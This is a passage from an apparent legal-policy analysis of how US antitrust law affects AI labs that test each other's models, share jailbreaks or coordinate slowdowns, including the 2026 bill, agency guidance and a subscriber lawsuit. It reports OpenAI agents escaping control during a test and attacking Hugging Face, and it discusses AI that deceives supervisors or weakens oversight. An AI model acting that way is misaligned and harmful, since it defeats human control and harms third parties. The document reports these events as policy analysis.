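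After the export controls, Anthropic said it was developing common standards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A shared scale would let each company explain its decisions more clearly. But if the companies also agreed to withdraw any model that reached a certain score, or agreed that none of them needed to act below it, they would be making a joint decision about their products.

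### How far antitrust fear has changed conduct

Meserole's testimony is the best public evidence so far that antitrust concern has limited cooperation between labs. He said under oath that a specific conversation had not taken place because of that concern. The anonymous employees Just Security had heard from blamed their lawyers in more general terms.

Meserole also had an interest in the answer, because the Forum depends on the industry's support and its members would gain from greater protection against lawsuits and from any joint action that slowed cheaper competitors. He said he was not advocating particular policies, but in his written testimony he asked for clear antitrust guidance and singled out distillation in a footnote. The labs have made similar requests. Their interest is a good reason to discount broad claims that antitrust law prevents safety work, but a weaker reason to doubt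 Meserole's specific claim, since people at all six member companies would know if it were false.

The testimony leaves out what the companies would have discussed. Their lawyers were right to be careful if the companies wanted to discuss refusing the same customers or holding back models together, because those plans could harm buyers. But if the companies only wanted to agree on a faster way to exchange technical warnings, the lawyers' caution made them somewhat less secure and did little to protect competition.

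Independent evidence supports the idea that legal advice can discourage companies from sharing information. The agencies, which did not stand to gain from weaker antitrust law, said in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their advisers had raised antitrust concerns. According to Just Security, the 2015 exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of what they could do.

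Other evidence suggests that antitrust fears affect cooperation on some subjects much more than others. The Forum's members had exchanged jailbreaks for about a year under existing law, and Anthropic gave Google an unreleased model without announcing any antitrust clearance. Just Security calls antitrust a central obstacle but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

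The evidence is weakest for longer government access. Just Security discusses what would happen if several labs wanted to offer more than 30 days, but names no lab that did. The industry officials in BGR's account wanted less time than the government first proposed. Some may have feared losing sales to a competitor that gave the government less time, a problem a joint promise would solve. Others may have wanted to launch sooner, and an antitrust exemption would not change their minds.

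## Proposals for agency guidance and a new statute in 2026

The agencies began work on replacing their withdrawn guidelines on 23 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and took public comments until 24 April. In July a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a stronger remedy, an antitrust exemption for AI. New guidelines could make it easier for a lab's lawyer to approve a joint test but could do little for labs that wanted to delay a release together.

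### What commenters asked the agencies for

The agencies asked whether they should issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and which technologies and business practices it should cover. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, the topics the agencies raised included joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, shared data for training AI, and information about cyber threats. Several commenters also raised AI safety.

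ICLE wanted the agencies to restore the old safety zone for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and to set a higher limit of 25% for joint research, as the EU does. It argued that companies invest too little in research because competitors and customers get some of the benefit for free, and that sharing the cost helps correct this. A research project that outgrew the limit would stay protected for two years, so that the partners would not face new legal risk as soon as their work succeeded.

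These limits would not help the leading labs much. In the earlier example, five developers had 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of sales. Of the ten possible pairs, only the two smallest developers would qualify, with a combined share of exactly 20%. Raising the limit to 25% would not add any pairs.

ICLE also proposed protecting some data sharing regardless of the companies' market share. An independent party would have to run the arrangement and offer access on equal terms. The data would have to be aggregated or anonymised, and could not include current prices or business plans. A detailed report on one lab's next model could not meet the requirement for aggregated data, and might well reveal business plans.

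A proposal from Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, fits joint testing much better. He asked the agencies to say that they would not ordinarily challenge research ventures limited to "research, testing, or pre-commercialization development". The partners would have to stay free to compete in selling their products, and would need safeguards against exchanging sensitive information unrelated to the project. He also wanted protection for common safety tests and red-teaming protocols (rules for deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), but not for agreements on prices or output.

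Abbott set no limit on market share, because he thinks current shares are a poor guide in an industry that changes so quickly. Having no limit would let the two largest labs test each other's unreleased models, but it would remove the main check on how much competition remained. The agencies could combine his list of permitted activities with the requirement in their old research zone that at least three other independent efforts exist.

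CEI asked for a safe harbour covering AI security and AI safety, including hallucinations and "model drift", a gradual change in how a model behaves. It also asked the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cybersecurity to cover jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data. The update would be a modest change, but a safe harbour for work on hallucinations would be harder to limit, because such work is also product research.

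The research organisation RAND and the Law Reform Institute also urged the agencies to give guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. The Institute wanted Congress to act as well. Its lawyers had drafted a legislative proposal in 2025 and later advised the sponsors of the July bill. The state attorneys general, however, had opposed exceptions for particular industries in their comment.

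The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Several wanted safe harbours back, and one said lawyers had relied on the old health-care rules even more than on the 2000 Guidelines. There was no sign of replacement guidelines by mid-November.

### What the July bill would protect

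The sponsors presented their bill mainly as a response to Chinese copying and espionage. A release from Senator Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), described it as a way for American companies to defend themselves together. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes well beyond espionage. It would protect cooperation against six kinds of risk from AI:

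1. A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or a company it controls, steals, distils, develops or uses an AI system in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. The system substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. It disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
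4. It substantially weakens people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
5. It improves itself, or helps other AI to improve without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
6. It is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of the first five, or that benefits a covered nation.

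The bill would treat two types of cooperation differently. In the first, organisations could exchange information or assistance on a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so it probably includes access to a model. The largest labs, small developers and independent evaluators could all take part. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, meaning that only an insubstantial part of what they did could serve any other purpose.

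The second type is an agreement to delay or limit AI development, testing or release. Before starting, the companies would have to send DOJ a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need DOJ's approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill would not limit how long a delay could last.

Any company that received information or assistance would need reasonable internal controls to limit the use of either for other purposes. A recipient that used the information to plan its own products would lose the exemption. The company that supplied the information in good faith might keep the exemption, because this condition applies only to recipients.

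The exemption would work as an affirmative defence. A plaintiff could still sue, but the labs would owe no damages if they could show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill requires. The defence would apply to both federal and state antitrust claims, at least where state law is consistent with federal law.

A careful lawyer would still want an NCRPA notification if the bill became law. Customers in the earlier hypothetical claim could collect $160 million, or about $66.2 million after a notification. Suppose those customers would win unless the labs proved the new defence, and the labs have an 80% chance of proving it. The labs' expected liability would be $32 million (20% of $160 million) without a notification and about $13 million with one.

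DOJ could ask a court to stop the cooperation. If the labs failed to prove their defence, ordinary antitrust law would apply. If they proved it, DOJ would have to show that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. It could not stop a protected delay just by showing that customers were paying more or waiting longer.

DOJ would also have to keep notices of planned delays secret, and could use them only to seek an injunction. Secrecy would protect details of an unreleased model and of the danger it posed. But customers might not learn that competing labs had agreed to withhold a product, so they would be less likely to sue if the labs' safety reason was false. The NCRPA instead requires a public notice.

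Just Security's contributors think the safeguards make it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the bill. This is more plausible for information exchanges than for delays, because the bill keeps notices confidential and sets no time limit. Requiring publication of each delay's existence and length, while keeping the dangerous details secret, would fix part of the problem.

### The March tests under the bill

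The bill would protect much of the work in the March example, where Labs A and B tested each other's unreleased models, but the labs would have to keep that work separate from ordinary product research.

| Part of the tests | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Checking whether A's model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Yes, if the labs have no other substantial purpose |
| Checking whether the model deceives its supervisors | Probably, if the deception could seriously weaken their control |
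| Checking for invented facts or flattery | Usually not |
| Sharing a method for blocking dangerous answers | Yes, if B uses it for security and limits other uses |
| Telling B when A will launch | Only if B needs the date to deal with a covered risk |
| Exchanging prices or running costs | No |
| Promising not to launch until both tests are finished | Only if the labs first notify DOJ and identify a specific covered risk |

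The bill would have covered only part of the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic. Helping a user make a biological weapon is a covered risk, but helping with an ordinary explosive generally is not. Encouraging a delusional user and getting a factual question wrong are not covered either. The labs would hardly need the exemption to repeat those tests on released models, but it would be more useful for unreleased ones.

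If Labs A and B put all their tests in one contract, a plaintiff could argue that the uncovered tests were a substantial part of the project and that the whole project therefore lost its exemption. The labs might answer that each test was a separate action. They could avoid the argument by using one contract for the six covered risks and another for everything else.

The bill's list of information that companies cannot exchange covers only prices and costs, whereas the 2015 cybersecurity law also excludes plans for future competition. Because the bill does not list launch dates, it would give the labs more room to discuss an unreleased model. If lab A discovers a flaw that also affects lab B's model, B may need to know how soon A's model will reach the public. But A's launch calendar for the rest of the year would not help B fix the flaw.

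B's exemption would also depend on how it uses the results. Suppose B again postpones its launch after seeing serious faults in A's model. Even without an agreement to delay, B would lose the exemption for receiving the test results if its managers used them to choose the new date, because B would have used protected information for a commercial purpose.

A promise to wait for each other's tests would be the hardest part to protect, because the labs' notice to DOJ must describe a specific risk and, before March, they may not know what danger they will find. They could name biological weapons in advance if they had good reason to worry about them. If they found a different danger during the tests, they would need to send another notice before agreeing to delay because of it.

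Under the bill, labs could also agree to limit their own testing. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, several labs might have agreed not to run similar evaluations until they could isolate their agents properly. Just Security suggests that labs might also want to let the government evaluate models at earlier stages. Labs would need the exemption only if they agreed with each other to wait for the results.

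### The bill in Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 23 July. The House bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House, 2026), was introduced the same day, had nine sponsors from both parties and was referred to the Judiciary Committee. In late August, that referral was still the latest House action listed on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

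The exemption's supporters also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 17 September 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. But the headline uses only the word "sought", so the report does not establish that the exemption was still in the bill by September.

Later reports leave it unclear whether the final defence bill will include the antitrust exemption. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had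 approved adding three bills on AI chips and might release the final text within days. She did not mention the antitrust exemption, but because her article was about chips, the omission is weak evidence that negotiators had left it out.

As of early December, Congress had not enacted the exemption, and nobody had publicly confirmed that the final defence bill contained it. If the current Congress ends without passing it, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

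*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November election. Two of the House bill's sponsors, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, became co-chairs of a new group of House members working on AI safety. The exemption would have supporters in the new Congress, but many Democrats there had promised to investigate technology companies and might be reluctant to give them antitrust protection.

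### Which instrument binds whom

An exemption is only one of several ways to reduce the labs' legal risk.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it acts | Use for a joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Nobody, though they state how DOJ and the FTC intend to enforce the law | No result almost nine months after the inquiry opened | Very little |
| Business review letter | Nobody strictly, though DOJ normally follows it for the companies and plan it describes | Eleven days or less in an emergency; four to eight months in two complex cases | DOJ could decline to sue, but others could still do so |
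| Amended NCRPA | Courts, the agencies, states and private plaintiffs | After Congress acts, as soon as companies file a notice for the damages limit | Limited, unless Congress removes the exclusion for output limits |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Courts, the agencies, states and private plaintiffs, if companies prove they followed it | About three months for a COVID-19 agreement in 2020 | Possible if the government sponsors it |
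| Exemption in the July bill | Courts, the agencies, states and private plaintiffs, if companies prove their defence | After Congress acts, immediately for exchanges and after a notice for delays | Strong |

Guidelines would help most with planned tests, because a lab's lawyer could compare the plan with the agencies' examples before anyone shared a model. Like the 2014 cybersecurity statement, they would not bind private plaintiffs. Congress followed that statement with an antitrust exemption 20 months later.

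A business review letter would suit two labs that already know what they want to test. They could describe the access controls, the team and the planned reports, and ask DOJ to approve a programme covering several future models. The letter would be less useful to an engineer with an urgent warning, so the labs could ask DOJ in advance to approve rules for sending such warnings.

Congress could amend the NCRPA to name joint AI safety evaluations and allow faster notice for urgent exchanges that have no formal contract. This would be a smaller change than an exemption and would suit ordinary joint testing better, because courts could still stop a project that harmed competition.

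The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence, already offers another way to reduce antitrust risk. Under Section 708, the government can bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement when it finds a threat to national defence, a term that includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. In May 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement to supply medical equipment, which took effect that August.

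Government officials could use this procedure to organise pre-release tests for dangerous cyber abilities. They would have to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, so the labs could not start the process themselves. The procedure would therefore be slow for routine research, but it offers better protection against a secret cartel than the July bill does. It might be the best existing option for a coordinated pause during an emergency.

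### Objections to an exemption

Critics worry that an exemption would help the largest labs stay ahead. PYMNTS, a business news site, cited a report in The Hill that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies had raised this objection to a narrow waiver that Anthropic's chief executive proposed. Just Security replies that the July bill is open to every company, and that small developers currently have the fewest ways to cooperate.

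The reply is only partly convincing, because the exemption would let small developers work with each other but would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to admit them to their tests. Congress could require companies that set up a standing programme to admit any qualified developer. That would follow ICLE's condition of equal access and Abbott's objection to exclusion without a technical reason. The requirement would be excessive for two labs testing each other's models once.

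Delays affect competition differently. If only A and B agreed to hold back their next models, the three smaller developers could launch first and win customers from them. If all five agreed, no customer could get a new model from any of them. A delay would therefore be more effective for safety but more harmful to competition as more developers joined, so DOJ would have the most reason to scrutinize the agreements that the sponsors might consider most useful.

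Another objection is that the labs have not shown they need an exemption. Senator Schiff's office, in its summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), said legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on testing and safeguards as well as threats. Meserole's testimony supports this for distillation, but there is much less evidence that antitrust concerns have stopped tests of unreleased models. ICLE argues that the damage is in projects companies never start, which are hard to find. That is true, but companies in any industry could make the same argument.

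The labs could get better evidence by asking DOJ for a letter about a specific pre-release test. If DOJ refused to answer or took eight months, the labs could show Congress that the existing procedure did not work. If DOJ approved the plan quickly, they might not need an exemption for testing, but they would still have a stronger case for protecting urgent warnings, because even a short review could be too slow.

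Opponents also point to the history of antitrust exemptions. Congress exempted much of the insurance business in 1945 and did not withdraw that protection from health insurers until January 2021. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel warned that technology could make an AI exemption's rules obsolete, and that short-term politics might shape them. The July bill has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass another law to correct a mistake. An expiry date would force lawmakers to review the exemption, but companies could then lose protection for reasons unrelated to antitrust, as they did when the 2015 cybersecurity law repeatedly lapsed.

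The Chamber asked its experts whether antitrust law should give special protection to AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published seven anonymous answers. Most experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, and several recommended business review letters. One wanted "an exemption or guidance" for any explicit coordination. The panel's resistance to an exemption is notable because the Chamber represents businesses, which often favour lighter antitrust enforcement.

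However, the panel was asked about slowing releases. An expert who opposed an exemption for a joint delay might accept one for warnings about a jailbreak. The panel's answers are therefore a better reason to drop the part of the bill on delays than to reject the part on information and assistance. Congress could pass only the part on information and assistance, and two labs that wanted to test each other's unreleased models would lose very little.

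One expert thought that even the Chamber conceded too much in arguing for reliance on existing law, because its argument seemed to let agencies weigh safety against harm to competition. The Supreme Court had arguably ruled that out in the engineers' case, and the expert doubted that the agencies were qualified to do it. This is partly why guidelines can offer little protection for a joint delay, since the agencies can promise not to sue, but only Congress or the Court can change what a judge may count as a justification.

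Another expert wanted to regulate frontier AI directly, instead of creating an exemption or issuing guidance, because developers' own incentives do not make them protect the public. An exemption would let two willing labs test each other's models, but a law requiring independent tests before release would also cover a lab that refused.

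## Calls to slow development, a lawsuit and the enforcers' replies, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to slow development of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Within a week, four of the companies' customers had sued, claiming that the labs had made an illegal agreement in public.

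According to Holland & Knight, Amodei gave two main reasons for acting. The first was that labs were using AI to build better AI, which shortened the time between model generations. The second was that OpenAI had lost control of about 1,200 agents during a test in July, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei first proposed that labs let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Evaluators from an organisation such as METR would have continuing access, much like an employee's, to a lab's internal systems, training and safety practices. They would check that the lab followed its own safety rules and report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

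A lab can hire outside evaluators without making any agreement with a competitor. It would sign a contract with METR, which sells no competing model, and the contract need not limit what the lab sells. If Anthropic hired evaluators and OpenAI then did the same because customers asked why it had none, that would still be OpenAI's own decision. But if the two labs promised each other that neither would launch a model until its evaluators approved, that would be an agreement between competitors.

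Amodei next proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to meet agreed safety conditions before continuing. He also suggested limits on computing power, how labs train models, and the use of AI to improve AI. The table shows what competitors might agree on in each case.

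| Subject | A possible agreement | How it could harm customers | What a lab could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoints | Stop work on any model that reaches a set level until it passes agreed tests | A useful model arrives later | Publish its own checkpoint and obey it |
| Computing power | Train no model with more than a set amount | Every lab's next model is less capable | Set its own budget |
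| Training runs | Start no run of a certain kind before a shared date | All the labs fall behind schedule together | Postpone its own run |
| AI that improves AI | Keep AI out of agreed parts of research | New products take longer and cost more | Keep people in charge of its own research |

A limit on computing power could also harm the companies that sell it. If five labs each planned to spend $10 billion on training but agreed to stop at $7 billion, chipmakers and cloud companies would lose $15 billion in sales, and some might sue. Each lab would also save $3 billion, so a plaintiff could argue that the labs had a financial reason to call the limit a safety measure.

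A shared checkpoint is easier to defend if the labs agree only on how to measure the danger and each decides separately how to respond to the result, as with the common jailbreak scale.

Amodei's final step was cooperation with other governments, including undemocratic ones, and inspections to check that everyone complied. Governments would have to negotiate most of this. A treaty that Congress turned into law could require American labs to slow down without any private agreement between them, but that is a distant prospect.

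### Whether the labs needed a waiver

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted would be legally difficult, and he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. He thought officials would not have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Neither DOJ nor the FTC can issue a waiver that binds everyone. The lawyers writing for Mondaq compare the proposed waiver with a statement the FTC published in January 2025 about workers who organise. The FTC could interpret the exemption for organised labour because Congress had already passed it, but no agency can create a new exemption by interpretation. Without a statute, Amodei's waiver would be a promise by the agencies not to sue, and the labs' customers could still sue.

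Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw less need to wait. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The disagreement had practical consequences because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly in talks with one another at the time.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Altman was talking about starting the work, and Anthropic had also started, by promising to admit evaluators. Under existing law, the three labs could discuss how to isolate an AI agent during a test, or exchange new jailbreaks, so Altman's statement is right about these safer subjects. It would be poor advice on discussing how long each lab planned to delay its next model, because the labs would have much more trouble defending that conversation.

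Other companies, or the same ones in private, may have wanted a much broader exemption than Amodei's "narrow waiver". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The July bill before Congress would protect only some agreements to delay.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

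On 18 September, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California.

The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. Most of the coordination took place on 12 September, according to the complaint as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs' evidence is Amodei's essay and the public replies that day from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

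The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several leading labs asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety reasons. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Felstead made much the same distinction between voluntary pauses and an agreement to pause.

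Joint testing does not appear in Huamani's account of the complaint, and the plaintiffs' theory does not easily extend to it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither reported promising to delay anything. A subscriber could not claim that those tests had slowed a product based only on the companies' cooperation.

The suit could still affect joint testing if it goes ahead. The plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might include messages between the labs' safety researchers. A researcher's remark about a rival's unfinished model could then be used as evidence about a slowdown, even if it was made during an honest test. The labs therefore have good reason to keep launch plans out of those messages now.

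SpaceXAI wanted to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. This procedural ruling was still the latest reported in early December, and it does not show whether the judge thinks the labs made an agreement.

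Arbitration matters because each subscriber's loss is small. Suppose an illegal agreement delays a better model by two months, and the improvement is worth $3 a month to each subscriber. Each loses $6 and could recover $18 after a court triples the damages. Hardly anyone would sue alone for $18, but a class of 10 million subscribers could claim $180 million.

### What the complaint has to show

Before the plaintiffs can demand documents, their complaint has to pass the test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. In that case, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, but none of the companies had seriously tried to compete in its neighbours' territories, and the chief executive of one had said publicly that doing so might make quick money but would not be right.

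The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint in 2007, holding that a plaintiff needs "enough factual matter (taken as true) to suggest that an agreement was made". The plaintiff does not have to show at that stage that an agreement is probable, but similar behavior by several companies is not enough if each could just as well have been acting independently. The telephone companies were used to having their own territories to themselves, so each had an obvious reason to stay out of the others' territories without any promise from them. The Court also worried that defendants would settle weak cases to avoid the cost of searching their records.

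Unlike the telephone customers, the AI subscribers can point to public statements, which they say were the agreement itself. The judge can therefore read what the executives wrote and consider whether they promised to do anything. An executive can agree with an essay without promising to slow down, and saying that the industry should develop AI more carefully doesn't commit anyone to a date, a model or an amount of computing power. The plaintiffs would have strong evidence if Altman had replied that OpenAI would train no larger model before January provided Anthropic did the same.

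The phrase "providing this confidence" in Altman's reply is ambiguous. It could mean letting outsiders inspect OpenAI's safety work, which the company could do alone, or assuring competitors that OpenAI had slowed down. The first reading fits better with the rest of his statement, which called for federal requirements.

If the judge finds no promise in the public statements, the plaintiffs will have to rely on the surrounding circumstances. The table lists the main facts and the reasonable explanations on each side.

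| Fact | Why it might suggest an agreement | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of three competing labs endorsed the essay within a day | Competitors accepted a proposal quickly and publicly | The essay was major news, and executives often comment on news |
| The July statement described pressure not to slow down alone | A lab might slow down only if its rivals promised to do so too | The signatories wanted the government to solve that problem |
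| Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver | He knew that some of his plan might be illegal | He wanted permission before going further |
| OpenAI paused some of its training | Customers may wait longer for a new model | Its agents had just attacked another company |

The July statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence. In an earlier example, waiting another month cost a lab $50 million if it waited alone but only $10 million if every lab waited. If all the labs then waited, a judge might wonder why any of them had risked $50 million without a promise from the others. Courts treat conduct as a sign of agreement when it makes sense only as part of a joint plan.

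The risk of a serious accident changes that calculation. If a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its next training run will cause a $400 million accident, continuing has an expected cost of $80 million, so the lab would accept a $50 million loss to avoid it, whatever its competitors did. The senior employees who signed the July statement may also have been speaking for themselves, in which case their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

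OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of an agreement made on 12 September, because each had a cause inside the company. Holland & Knight says the company paused some training and slowed other work after the July attack, well before the essay appeared. A second pause followed another escape by its agents in late September, after the plaintiffs had sued. OpenAI said it would not resume training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

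Other patterns would look much worse for the labs. Suppose all four defendants suspended training above the same level of computing power in the same week, each for 60 days, though only one had suffered an accident. The shared limit and duration would be hard to explain without prior contact. Evidence that the labs checked on each other's compliance, or a private message asking whether everyone was "still in", would strengthen the inference that they had coordinated.

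Regular meetings would be weaker evidence of an illegal agreement. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing this case, upheld the dismissal of a suit against several guitar makers in 2015. The makers had adopted similar policies on advertised prices and attended the same trade association meetings. The court thought each could have acted for its own reasons, and going to meetings did not suggest an illegal agreement. A lab that takes part in safety discussions therefore has some protection, provided its later decisions would make sense without an agreement.

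Based on the reported allegations, the labs have the better argument. The executives endorsed a proposal whose author had written that parts of it would need government help, which suggests the labs had not yet agreed on those parts. The complaint may contain details that would change this assessment, such as private contacts before the essay appeared.

The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving harm. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, before a slowdown could have much affected what ChatGPT or Claude could do. To recover damages, they would need to show that subscribers had already lost something. They could seek a court order sooner, because federal law allows one to prevent a threatened loss, but the judge would want to know which improvement the agreement was going to delay.

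If the plaintiffs proved a promise to slow down, a court might treat it as an output restriction, apply the per se rule and refuse to consider the labs' safety reasons. The early argument over whether an agreement exists could therefore decide much of the case.

Public proposals carry a separate risk. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if the competitor never accepts, although subscribers cannot sue on that basis. In 2006 the FTC brought such a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon booklets. Its executives had used a call with investors to describe how the company and its only competitor could end a price war. Valassis settled. Amodei's essay differs because it discussed safety and asked for government support, but a lab's lawyers would still prefer that no executive publicly offer to delay a model if rivals do the same.

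### Suits that want the labs to stop

In November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models. This is the result that the subscribers object to. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, not antitrust law.

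Florida has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states have asked judges to block it from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that the AI respects human values, Hindustan Times reported.

A lab that obeys a court order in one of these suits has not conspired with its competitors, even if the order covers all of them. A settlement would need more care, because terms that limit competition can break antitrust law. For example, customers could challenge a deal in which the five companies jointly agreed to stop training for a year and the nonprofits dropped their case. Five separate promises would be safer, as long as none depended on the others.

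### What the enforcers said

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was the most openly suspicious of the labs' request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington. In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from new competitors. The largest labs can afford to comply with expensive safety rules more easily than a start-up can, and an exemption might let them help decide what those rules require.

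His objection is stronger against a joint slowdown than against joint testing, because a small developer may be unable to afford a shared checkpoint but can read published test results for free.

Stanley Woodward, who was running DOJ's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity when he made the offer. DOJ was also reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

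A meeting with DOJ does not give a lab clearance. A business review letter would at least put DOJ's position in writing, and a lab could use the meeting to find out whether DOJ would answer a request for one and how long that might take.

Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, argued that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating. He added that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products, and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

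In the comments Mondaq collected, none of the four supported a special exemption, but only Kanter and Woodward said much about whether labs could work together.

The labs could reasonably reply that the law is harder to apply than Kanter suggests. The agencies withdrew the 2000 Guidelines without replacing them while he and Khan were in charge. A lab may accept that most safety work is lawful but still not know whether its own plan to test an unreleased model is. New guidance would address that uncertainty better than repeated assurances.

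The subscribers' lawsuit also shows that enforcers cannot promise AI companies protection from private suits. The subscribers sued three days after the report of Ferguson's remarks, and their case did not depend on his views. The lawyers writing for Mondaq warn that private plaintiffs may sue AI companies over safety measures that regulators would accept. However, the subscribers' suit challenges an alleged slowdown, so it is poor evidence that ordinary joint testing will attract lawsuits.

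On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, a matter separate from the subscribers' claim. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law, and Axios described the inquiry as one into AI safety. Axios also reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei's essay cannot have prompted it.

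### Safety talks under the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies were Meta, Nvidia and all four defendants in the subscribers' case. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories are also to meet regularly and set safety standards.

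Each company can appoint an auditor or a board committee by itself, so those commitments carry little antitrust risk. The meetings need more care because they bring together companies that compete to sell AI and Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. If the labs used a meeting to agree on how much computing power to buy, they would be limiting both their own products and their purchases from Nvidia, another signatory.

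The President's signature does not provide the waiver Amodei asked for. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could not claim that the law forced it to follow a common standard. Unless the government organises the talks under the Defense Production Act, an official's presence may discourage improper discussion but not protect the companies from a lawsuit.

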